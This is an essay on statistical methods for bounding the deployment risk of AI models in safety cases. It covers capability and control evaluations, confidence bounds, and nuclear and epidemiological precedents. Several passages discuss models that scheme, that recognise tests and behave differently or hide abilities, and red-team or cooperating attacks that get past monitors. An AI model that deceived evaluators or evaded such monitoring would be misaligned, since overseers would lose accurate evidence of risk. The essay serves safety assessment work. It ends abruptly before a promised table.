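# Bounding rather than point-estimating risk in AI safety cases

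## Safety cases, evaluations and the gap between a test result and a risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the form to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and builders of high-rise housing took it up later. Since 2024 it has spread to advanced AI models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

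Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from tests. A test yields a number, such as the share of attempts in which a model completed a dangerous task. But the decision to release the model depends on the target quantity, which is the risk of harm once people are using it. A developer can give a single best guess at this risk, called a point estimate, or can bound it by stating the highest risk, and sometimes also the lowest, that is consistent with the evidence and some declared assumptions.

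Point estimates are simpler to use than bounds. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a scenario in which an organisation accepts a system because testing and field data give a risk score of 0.18, below its limit of 0.25. The scenario gives no range for the 0.18. If the true value could plausibly be 0.30, the comparison doesn't establish that the risk is within the limit.

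### Inability and control arguments

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) ask the developer to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of deployment is below an agreed threshold, for example 0.1%. They illustrate the available arguments with four reasons to believe that a robber will not steal a diamond: the robber is an infant (inability), the robber is in jail (control), the robber does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security firm vouches for the diamond's safety (deference). Tests bear most directly on inability and control.

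In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not do the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. Nobody can safely test whether a model can build a weapon, so testers use safer proxy tasks instead. A red team, meaning people or models assigned to make the system fail, lists the ways someone could use the model to cause the harm. The team then designs the proxy tasks so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. Testers train and prompt the model to do as well as it can on these tasks, a step known as elicitation. If the model still fails, the developer infers that it could not do the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out the same steps for cyberattacks, from risk models to proxy tasks to results.

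In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model may well be capable of the harm but claims that safeguards such as monitoring would stop it. A control evaluation tests this claim. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it, a human red team takes over every untrusted model in a scenario and tries to get a harmful action past the safeguards.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how often a model succeeds at proxy tasks with the testers' elicitation, but a safety case requires knowing how often it would succeed at the real task with whatever elicitation users apply. A control evaluation measures how often the red team's attacks succeed, but the safety case requires knowing how often the deployed model's own attacks would succeed. The measured rate can substitute for the rate in deployment only if the red team attacks at least as well as the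 model could.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, show where each argument enters a calculation of risk. Their subject is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They write the risk as a product:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

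An inability argument can lower the first factor or the last, and a control argument lowers the last. Balesni and colleagues consider the science behind the middle factor too immature to support a safety case. A cautious assessor can set that factor to 1. The product is then an upper bound on the risk, provided that the other two factors are also upper bounds. Balesni and colleagues warn that any numbers used in the formula today would very likely be miscalibrated, which is a reason to prefer bounds to best guesses.

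Inability arguments weaken as models improve. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) wrote in 2024 that the models of the time lacked the abilities behind certain severe risks, so capability tests were enough. It added that much more capable models might need other arguments. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on inability arguments and later on control arguments.

Feakins and colleagues object to how AI researchers have adapted safety cases. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of design decisions made during development, and tests confirm this. They argue that AI developers mostly write safety cases at the end, and that these amount to saying that the developer looked for problems and found none. If they are right, an AI safety case depends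 almost entirely on the inference from test results to risk.

### A running example

In an invented example, a developer wants to argue that a model cannot break into company networks. Testers build 30 proxy tasks and run the model ten times on each, for 300 runs in total. The model never succeeds. The developer and the reviewers agreed beforehand that they could tolerate a success rate of 2% per run. The target quantity is the model's success rate per attempt in deployment, when real users direct it at real networks with their own prompts and tools.

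The point estimate is 0% (0 successes out of 300), well below 2%. Three gaps separate this estimate from the target quantity.

### Too few trials

The sampling gap is the effect of chance in a limited number of runs. If the model's true success rate on these tasks is 0.5% and the runs are independent, it will fail all 300 with probability 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. Observing no successes is therefore quite compatible with a true success rate above zero.

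A confidence bound deals with this gap. It is a limit computed from a finite sample by a method that is wrong at most a stated share of the time, such as 5%. For 300 independent runs without a success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses the same arithmetic to plan a test and finds that 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%.

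More testing closes this gap. With enough runs, the bound gets arbitrarily close to the true success rate on these 30 tasks, under these prompts, in this test environment.

### Tests that differ from deployment

That rate is still not the target quantity. Economists have separated sampling error from identification since the 1940s, when Tjalling Koopmans proposed a thought experiment that Charles Manski discusses in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022). Suppose we knew the probability distribution of the observations exactly, as if from an infinite sample. Anything still unknown would be a problem of identification, which more observations of the same kind cannot solve.

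In the running example, the testers could run each task a million times and still not know how the model performs with a user's better tools, or on networks unlike those in the test. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) puts the difference into a formula. Some feature of the context, hidden from the evaluator, switches the model between two kinds of behaviour, and the deployment risk is

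R = p × ℓ₁ + (1 − p) × ℓ₀

where p is the share of deployment inputs with the feature, ℓ₁ is the average harm when it is present and ℓ₀ the average harm when it is absent. Suppose that the model never succeeds without the feature, succeeds half the time with it, and meets it in 10% of real use. The deployment success rate is then 5%, more than twice the tolerable level. If the feature never occurs in the test environment, the testers will record zero successes however long they continue.

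Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about averages in *The Evaluation Differential*. They compare two hypothetical models on a behaviour scored from 0 to 1. One scores 1 in every test-like context and 0 in every deployment-like context, and the other scores 0.5 everywhere. Averaged over an equal mix of contexts, both score 0.5. The average does not show whether a model's behaviour depends on the setting, however many runs it includes. To find out, an evaluator has to score the two kinds of context separately.

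Their worked example shows how this can undermine a safety claim. A model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the safety case tolerates up to 10% in deployment. Other evidence suggests that being in a test suppresses the behaviour by 20 percentage points, so the deployment rate is 25%. If the 5% came from 10,000 independent test runs, its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 4.6% to 5.4%. That interval is narrow and correctly computed, but it is about 20 percentage points below the deployment rate.

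The same problem appears in real survey data. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of first-dose vaccination among Indian adults in 2021 with official records. The larger survey, which was not a probability sample, had a median of 25,000 respondents and an average error of 37%. The smaller survey was more carefully designed and had a median of 2,700 respondents and an average error of 14%. A simple random sample of 25,000 would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, so anyone who judged precision by sample size would have trusted the less accurate survey more.

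An identified range is the set of values that the target quantity could still take even with unlimited data of the same kind. Working it out is called partial identification, though *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reserves that term for cases where the set is smaller than the logical range of possibilities but larger than a single point. In the running example, the test data alone leave the deployment success rate anywhere between 0% and 100%. To narrow this range, the assessor has to add a linking assumption, which connects behaviour under test to behaviour in deployment. If the assessor can defend the assumption that deployment adds at most three percentage points to the test rate, and the test rate really is zero, the identified range is 0% to 3%, which still includes values above the 2% limit. Manski's bounds, the standard tools for this work, show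 how much each assumption narrows the range.

### A wrong account of how harm arises

The testers may also be studying the wrong route to harm, a problem separate from the two gaps above. In the running example, attackers might get into company networks by having the model write persuasive emails to employees, an ability that none of the 30 tasks tests. Balesni and colleagues say that every inability argument assumes the evaluations cover all the routes to harm, and that there is no agreed procedure for ensuring this. Clymer and colleagues say that red teams will miss some routes.

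Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, supply the standard treatment of model error. A risk calculation gives the probability of catastrophe on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in a thousand, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is also a favorable assumption for the report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a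 large medical database would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and retraction catches only conspicuous errors.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but they point out that when the estimate is already tiny, practically any other value is higher. They also say that the correction hardly matters for moderate risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. That depends on their small allowance for error, and for AI the allowance may have to be much larger. In the running example, suppose that the success rate is 1% if the argument is sound. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that there is a 5% chance that the tasks miss the real route to harm, and that the success rate is 30% if they do. The expected rate is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30%, or 2.45%, which is over the limit. Another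 thousand runs of the same 30 tasks would not change the 5% or the 30%.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear regulators have worked with these distinctions for decades. When a nuclear plant operator uses a risk calculation to support a change to its licence, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects it to address three types of uncertainty, described in Regulatory Guide 1.174 (2018). Parameter uncertainty concerns the inputs, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty arises where experts disagree about how to represent something, such as human error in the control room. Completeness uncertainty comes from whatever the analysis leaves out.

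The NRC uses both point estimates and explicit uncertainty analysis, so *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) draws too sharp a contrast when it says that nuclear regulators rely on uncertainty analysis rather than point estimates. The NRC's first comparison uses a single number, the mean of a probability distribution that accounts for parameter uncertainty. The operator must then identify the alternative assumptions that would move the result closer to the limit, and either show that the plant still meets the guidelines under them or explain why they do not apply. The NRC wants more analysis the closer the result is to the limit, and a simple bounding calculation may be enough for a result far below it.

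Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, tell operators to address known omissions either by extending the model or by using a conservative or bounding analysis. For unknown omissions, the guidance relies on safety margins and other protections outside the calculation. It also asks whether the assumption chosen for each source of model uncertainty has a conservative bias, so operators cannot take the direction of an error for granted.

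AI developers have no equivalent rulebook. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes guidance on using risk analyses in safety cases as still underdeveloped.

A capable AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, a problem that reactor engineers largely do not face because a pump works the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to the analysis. Recognition alone does not show that a model behaves differently, but it makes a difference possible, and a model that hides an ability would produce the same test result as one that lacks it. Navaie goes further and suggests that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of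 deception.

According to Kaur, this reduces the effective sample size. If a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, that policy shapes everything the evaluator sees and limits how much all the runs together can reveal. Under the usual formula, the 300 failures in the running example would still count as independent, even though the testers had in effect watched one policy play out 300 times.

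## How to check a claim that every error overstates the risk

A developer who cannot make a test match deployment can still argue that the differences make the test overstate the risk. If the red team is more skilled than real attackers and the tasks are easier than real ones, the true risk should be lower than the number in the safety case. Safety engineers call such a number conservative. A number can be conservative only relative to a particular quantity, which the claim has to name. A test of a model with its refusals removed may overstate how often the released model will help an attacker, but not how often a stolen copy would help after the thief has retrained it.

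Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, make this claim step by step for a hypothetical AI assistant whose safeguards stop novices from getting help with large-scale harm. They write that some of their risk model's assumptions are false but that all can be made conservative. For several steps, including the choice of test requests and the risk model's input values, the only evidence they list is "expert assessment".

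Whether an error counts as conservative can depend on expert judgement. In the test, the developer patches the safeguards every 24 hours or as soon as the red team has got three harmful requests answered. In deployment, the developer patches only every 24 hours. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues count this difference as conservative because experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. If a novice could use ten, the test would understate the risk, because faster patching makes the red team's job harder.

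### Writing the claim down

A developer can make the claim checkable by writing down six things for each source of error: the target quantity, the claimed direction of the error, the reason for expecting that direction, the evidence for it, the largest plausible size of the error, and what would reverse its direction. Epidemiologists use similar lists. For errors in measuring people's exposure, *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* recommends recording the type, probability and direction of the bias and, if possible, its magnitude.

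Rules from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) can help fill in such a list. EFSA's *Identifying uncertainties* tells assessors to examine their methods as well as their data, because the usual frameworks for appraising evidence generally ignore methods. Assessors may use plus and minus signs to show the direction and size of an error, but EFSA asks them to define each sign in numbers. If they cannot quantify an error, EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis* tells them to explain how it affects the result and why it is hard to quantify, and to avoid any word that implies it is small or unlikely. Under that rule, a safety case could not call an unquantified error "minor".

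The table below applies the six headings to the running example, in which 300 failed runs gave an upper bound of 1% and the tolerable rate is 2%. The target quantity in every row is the success rate per attempt in deployment. The evidence and sizes are invented.

| Error source | Direction claimed, and why | Evidence for the direction | Largest plausible size | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
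| Testers removed the model's refusals | Overstates: real users will meet refusals | The released model refuses half of the tasks | Under 1 point | Removing refusals also damaged the model's skill |
| Testers wrote the prompts and tools | Overstates: testers know the model better than most users do | None yet; an outside team could try with the same budget | 3 points, in the unsafe direction | A user publishes a better tool after release |
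| The test networks have no defenders | Overstates: many real networks have them | Professional testers do better on the tasks than on real networks | Under 1 point | Real networks have easier ways in, such as deceiving staff |
| Software decides which runs succeeded | Understates: it can miss a success | It recognises 18 of 20 planted successes | About 0.1 point (1% ÷ 0.9 is 1.1%) | It also counts some failures as successes |

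Errors that understate the risk can be much larger than errors that overstate it. The point estimate is 0%, and the true rate can't be lower, so no error can make that estimate too high. An error can make the 1% bound too high, but by at most one percentage point. Even if a developer lists ten errors that overstate the risk and only one that understates it, the one could outweigh the other ten.

A control evaluation needs a separate table because its target quantity is different. Suppose a developer uses a model as a coding agent, a second model monitors its actions, and human reviewers check whatever the monitor flags. A red team makes 200 attacks, and six (3%) get through. The target quantity is the share of the deployed model's own attacks that would get through.

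| Error source | Direction claimed, and why | Evidence for the direction | Largest plausible size | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The red team plans the attacks | Overstates: the team has read the monitor's instructions | Only 1% of attacks planned by the model get through | 2 points | The model held back when asked to attack |
| An attack counts if any step of it succeeds | Overstates: some steps do no harm alone | Experts judge two of the six successful attacks harmless | 1 point | Harmless steps add up over many tasks |
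| Reviewers know that attacks are common | Understates: they are more alert than in normal work | They miss more attacks when attacks are rare | 4 points | The many alerts in the test tire them |
| The red team attacks one task at a time | Understates: copies of the model could cooperate | None | Unknown | Cooperation leaves more traces for the monitor |

The claim that every error overstates the risk fails here. Correcting the first two errors could lower the estimated rate towards zero, but correcting for the reviewers' alertness alone could raise it to 7%.

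### When cautious inputs give a cautious answer

Getting the direction of each input right is not enough if the calculation then reverses it. Write the risk as f(x₁, …, xₖ), where each x is an input such as the number of attacks per year. Suppose that the developer sets every input at or above its true value. The calculated risk will be at or above the true risk if f never falls when any input rises, over the whole range of values under consideration. To see why, start from the true inputs and replace them with the higher values one at a time. No replacement lowers f, so the final result cannot be below the first. (If f falls throughout as an input rises, as it may for the quality of a monitor, the cautious choice is a low value.)

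A developer who raises an input slightly and sees the calculated risk go up has checked only part of that input's range. The formula also has to include every relevant error, or it will give an upper bound on something other than the target quantity.

The risk model of Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues shows how easily the condition can fail. They want to know the uplift, meaning the expected harm that the assistant adds to what would have happened without it. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is

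U = a × D × ∫ [p₁(t) − p₀(t)] g(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, and g(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The chance of success after time t is p₁(t) with the assistant and its safeguards, and p₀(t) with no assistant. If the assistant helps attackers on balance, U rises with a and D. But it falls as p₀ rises. Experts who are cautious about how dangerous the world already is will choose a high p₀, and so understate what the assistant adds.

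Assuming that attackers spend more time can raise or lower U. In an invented example, three months of work succeeds 2% of the time without the assistant and 10% with it, while two years of work succeeds 40% of the time without it and 45% with it. Assuming two years instead of three months raises the total risk but lowers the uplift from eight percentage points to five.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove whether a simplification overstates or understates the risk. Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, study a system with a constant but unknown probability of failing each time it is used. They prove that replacing the full distribution of that probability with its average can only understate the chance of getting through many uses without a failure. If the failure probability is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, the chance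 of surviving 100 uses is about 57%. Using the average of 1% gives 37%, which overstates the risk and so errs on the safe side.

The guarantee does not hold for every system with several components. Suppose an attack has to get past two monitors. Each is equally likely to miss none of the attacks or 20% of them, and because both run on the same underlying model, either both miss none or both miss 20%. Each monitor's average miss rate is 10%, and multiplying the averages suggests that 1% of attacks get past both. The correct average is 2%, because there is an even chance that 4% get past both. The simplification that was safe for one component therefore underestimates the risk by half in this case.

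### Frequent misbehaviour and early detection

Assuming that a model misbehaves frequently may understate the risk. That assumption raises the expected harm from a model in use, but it also raises the chance that the developer notices the problem early and withdraws the model.

Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, work out the balance for faults in software. A fault causes failures at a rate λ, and engineers remove it as soon as it causes one. The chance that it survives a period of use T is e^(−λT), so the expected failure rate afterwards is

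λ × e^(−λT)

This rises with λ until λ = 1/T, where it reaches its maximum of 1/(eT), or about 0.37/T, and then falls. A fault with a failure rate above 1/T does more damage if it survives, but it is so likely to be found that the expected damage is smaller.

The formula also applies to an AI model whose developer runs a pilot of 1,000 tasks, catches every instance of misbehaviour, and withdraws the model at the first one. If the model misbehaves in one task in 10,000, the expected rate after the pilot is about 90 instances per million tasks. At one in 1,000, it is about 370 per million. At one in 100, it is less than half an instance per million, because the developer would almost certainly have withdrawn the model during the pilot. A developer who assumed one in 100 to be careful would understate the expected rate about 800-fold if the true rate were one in 1,000.

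The worst value also depends on how good the detection is. Bishop and Bloomfield allow for d failures before engineers correct a fault, which amounts to replacing T with T/d. If ten instances of misbehaviour occur for each one that the developer acts on, the worst rate in the pilot becomes one in 100, and the expected rate afterwards is about 3,700 per million. The developer therefore has to search the whole range of λ for the peak, and repeat the search for each plausible level of detection. (Prior beliefs about a system can change direction in a similar way, being cautious for one question and optimistic for another.)

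In the formula from Balesni and colleagues, a cautious assessor sets the probability of scheming to 1. This is safe if it means only that the model certainly has hidden goals. But if the assessor also assumes that the model acts on them at every opportunity, the developer will seem likely to catch it early, and the estimated chance of an unacceptable outcome may be too low.

Bishop and Bloomfield assume that the failure rate is constant. A model that behaves well during the pilot and badly afterwards breaks this assumption, so a pilot with few or no failures is not evidence of a low failure rate after it.

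### Errors that shrink an effect

Studies that compare two groups often contain errors that make the groups look more alike than they are. Epidemiologists call this bias towards the null, meaning towards no effect. Suppose a disease affects 2% of people exposed to a chemical and 1% of everyone else, so exposure doubles the risk. If the two groups are the same size and a fifth of each is recorded in the wrong group, the apparent rates are 1.8% and 1.2%, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5.

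Whether this bias is reassuring depends on what the study claims. *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children's IQ* uses it to defend a finding of harm. Random errors in measuring exposure typically weaken an association, so if researchers still find one, the true association may be stronger. *Design Issues in Small-Area Studies of Environment and Health* warns that the same bias can hide a small effect and give false reassurance. An AI developer who reports that a model gives no dangerous help faces this second problem, because the bias can hide help that the model does give.

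The problem is acute in uplift trials, which measure how much access to AI improves people's performance at a task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends describing each trial by the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the comparison, which together define what the trial measures. The effect of having access can be smaller than the effect of using the AI. If AI raises success by 20 percentage points among people who use it, but only half of those with access use it, the measured effect is 10 points.

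Poor elicitation shrinks the effect too. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), some volunteers said the AI distracted them with too many questions, or that they had trouble aiming the camera that showed it their work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, says evaluators should rigorously test any custom interface beforehand. Most experts interviewed for it believed participants in tests of a model's maximum capability should have AI training or experience.

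*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and 77 also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

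The trial does not rule out that AI helps novices. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

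Some features of the trial probably made the effect look smaller. A few participants hardly used the models, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis, and many struggled to get accurate advice on assembling DNA. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, which is evidence against low use explaining the whole result, but people may also have used the models more when they were stuck. At least one feature could have made the effect look larger. The models ran without safety classifiers, so participants may have got more help than the public would.

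Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. Their upper figure of about 2.6 applies to novices using mid-2025 models much as these participants did. A developer would need further evidence to apply it to a newer model or to more skilled users.

### A bias on average and an error in one study

A study can understate the risk even if its method is biased toward overstating it. Bias is the average error over many imagined repetitions of the study, and any single result also contains chance error.

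In *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) simulated studies of 10,000 people in which some exposure records were wrong. In one case, half the people were exposed, the risk without exposure was 1%, exposure multiplied that risk by 1.5, and the records misclassified 20% of each group. The average estimate of the risk ratio was 1.28, so the bias was towards no effect, but 19% of the simulated studies still overestimated the ratio. When the risk without exposure was 10%, there were more cases and less chance error, and almost no study overestimated it. Jurek and colleagues conclude that unless the confidence interval is very narrow, researchers can say only that their result is more likely to be an underestimate than an overestimate.

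Even on average, errors can bias the result in the opposite direction from the one the usual rule predicts. The rule requires errors to be equally common in both groups and independent of errors in other variables. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* gives examples where roughly equal error rates are not enough. Hong and colleagues removed one likely source of unequal errors by not telling the assessors which group each sample came from.

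The same reasoning applies to a capability evaluation that is conservative on average. Suppose the model's success rate is 2% in deployment and 3% under test. In 300 independent test runs, the observed rate will still fall below 2% about 11% of the time. A developer with a sound argument that the test overstates risk on average therefore still needs a confidence bound.

### Testing the direction

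A developer can test whether a choice in the analysis overstates the risk by changing that choice alone and seeing how the estimate moves. Saunders and Burns did this for nuclear fire risk in *Characterizing Fire PRA Quantitative Models*, varying assumptions that many consider conservative and measuring the change in the estimated frequency of core damage. Knowing the size of a conservative error is also useful because too much caution has drawbacks. The Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate conservatism in safety cases* describes excessive conservatism as relatively common and lists among its symptoms a demand for far more safety measures than at comparable plants.

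*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to audits of chatbots. One language model plays the user, and another judges whether each conversation complies with a written policy. The result is a compliance rate, so a lower figure is more cautious. In the audit of responses to people in crisis, how the simulated user drew out the behaviour mattered most. The rates under the worst-case elicitation mode and a more natural mixture of modes differed by more than 30 percentage points. In the audit of inferring people's sensitive attributes, no choice tested moved the overall rate by more than about 6 points. A developer who measures how much caution a choice adds in one audit therefore cannot assume that it will add as much in another.

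The direction of an error can also fail to carry over. In their main case study, on deception, Fogliato and colleagues had three models judge the same conversations. The compliance rates were as follows.

| Judge | Auditing GPT-5.5 | Auditing Opus 4.7 | Auditing Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

An auditor who had tested only GPT-5.5 might have picked Opus 4.7 as the strictest judge, based on a two-point difference. With that judge, the rate for Opus 4.7 itself would have been 97%, compared with 64% under the GPT-5.5 judge. Small differences may also be noise. When Fogliato and colleagues repeated the conversations with GPT-5.5 using the same settings, the rate varied between 82% and 87%.

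Changing one choice at a time can miss combinations that raise a rate, because two changes that each lower it alone might raise it together. An auditor who wants to check the whole range therefore has to try every combination, which takes 32 audits for five choices with two options each.

This method also doesn't show which setting is right. Across 360 conversations, the three judges flagged 125, 68 and 11 as non-compliant. An auditor can estimate how many violations a judge misses by planting known ones and counting how many it finds. If a judge finds 18 of 20 planted violations, its miss rate is about 10%, so nine detected violations suggest about ten in total. But the auditor can plant only violations that somebody has thought of, and these may be easier to spot than real ones. Evaluators can also run this check with a whole model that has a known fault, as a positive control.

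Another check is to compare forecasts recorded in advance with the actual results. Before Hong and colleagues had their results, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, so they overstated the risk on that question. This is only one trial, although Hong and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters generally overestimate effects in social science.

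The misuse safety case of Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues would allow a more regular test. The developer forecasts the risk one month ahead and keeps red-teaming throughout deployment, so it could compare each forecast with the risk estimated a month later. If forecasts were independent and as likely to be too low as too high, five in a row would be too high only one time in 32. More real incidents than the developer forecast would count against a claim of conservatism, but a low number of reported incidents would not confirm it, because some incidents go unnoticed.

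Finally, a developer can pay outsiders to look for errors in the unsafe direction. A dispute over diesel exhaust shows what critics can find. Researchers who linked it to lung cancer had argued that errors in classifying exposure would weaken the association "in most scenarios". *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust*, a critical review, responded that patients might remember their past jobs differently from healthy people, and that confusion between distant categories of exposure can exaggerate a risk. It also pointed out that the reported effects were small, which is when Jurek and colleagues found overestimates to be more common. Those critics were looking for reasons the risk might be lower than reported, whereas critics of an AI safety case would look for reasons it might be higher.

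### Errors missing from the list

These checks don't cover errors that nobody has listed. In the running example, the errors that overstate the risk can lower the 1% bound by at most one percentage point. If the testers stopped the model after an hour but users let it work for days, and the extra time adds three percentage points to its success rate, the deployment rate could exceed the 2% limit even though every direction in the table is correct.

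A developer who sets out to show that a risk estimate is conservative will tend to find errors that overstate the risk, so even a long list of them doesn't show that the unlisted errors also overstate it. The developer can claim at most that the listed errors overstate the risk, and has to make a separate allowance for the rest, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg do when they include the probability that the whole argument is flawed.

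## Upper limits from a finite number of tests

The 1% bound in the running example comes from a short calculation. Let p be the model's true success rate per run. If the runs are independent, the model fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 300 runs all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate, p, is 0.99%. At any higher success rate, 300 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. For n runs, the bound solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that never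 appeared in a trial.

The 95% describes the method used to calculate the bound. An assessor would also need a prior belief about the model to say that the rate has a 95% probability of being under 1%. The confidence level is a choice, and at 99.9% the same 300 runs give a bound of 2.3%, which is over the tolerable 2%. A safety case also has to state whether it uses a one-sided or two-sided interval, because some software defaults to a two-sided one, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end and gives an upper limit of 1.2%.

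The usual formula for error bars, r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n) for n tests, fails when the observed rate r is zero, because the error bar then has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out this flaw in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and show that the formula also performs badly at other rates. In their simulated tests with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

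A bound also depends on how hard the testers looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers who find no side effects in a trial to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients took part, and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients.

### When some runs succeed

The Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934, extends the calculation to tests with x successes. The upper bound is the rate at which x or fewer successes would occur 5% of the time:

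Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summing from k = 0 to k = x

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With x = 0, this is the equation for zero failures of the safeguards or zero successes by the model. In the control evaluation described earlier, six of 200 attacks got past the monitor, so the observed rate is 3% and the upper bound is 5.8%.

In the running example, one success in 300 runs would raise the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%, and two would raise it to 2.1%. Two successes would therefore put the bound above the 2% limit, even though the observed rate would be only 0.7%.

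Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than necessary and recommend an approximation called the Wilson interval. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a safety case needs a method that achieves its stated confidence level at every possible true rate. For 300 clean runs, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 0.89%. A model with a true rate of 0.9% would produce 300 clean runs 6.6% of the time, so the bound would be too low more often than the 5% allowed.

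The testers must also fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose they plan 149 runs, just enough to bring the bound below 2% if the model never succeeds. If the model succeeds once, they continue to 236 runs, because one success in 236 also gives a bound just below 2%. A model with a true rate of exactly 2% would pass this procedure about 7.5% of the time, not 5%. The standard formula does not account for such extensions, but sequential testing methods can.

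The bound applies only to the settings tested. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) applied Clopper–Pearson to a single prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. They saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

### Repeated runs of the same task

The 300 runs in the running example are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks. If a model has failed a task nine times, a tenth failure is not much of a surprise, so the 300 runs contain less information than 300 runs on different tasks would. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

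design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If ρ is 0, runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks. If it is 1, every run of a task has the same result. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives an effective sample size. With ρ = 0.1 the design effect is 1.9, and the 300 runs are worth about 158.

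Kaur notes that putting the effective sample size into the zero-success formula is only a heuristic, because the design effect is a correction to a variance, not a count of trials. The proper method is a beta-binomial model, in which each task's success rate is drawn from a beta distribution. The table shows the upper bound for the running example under both methods.

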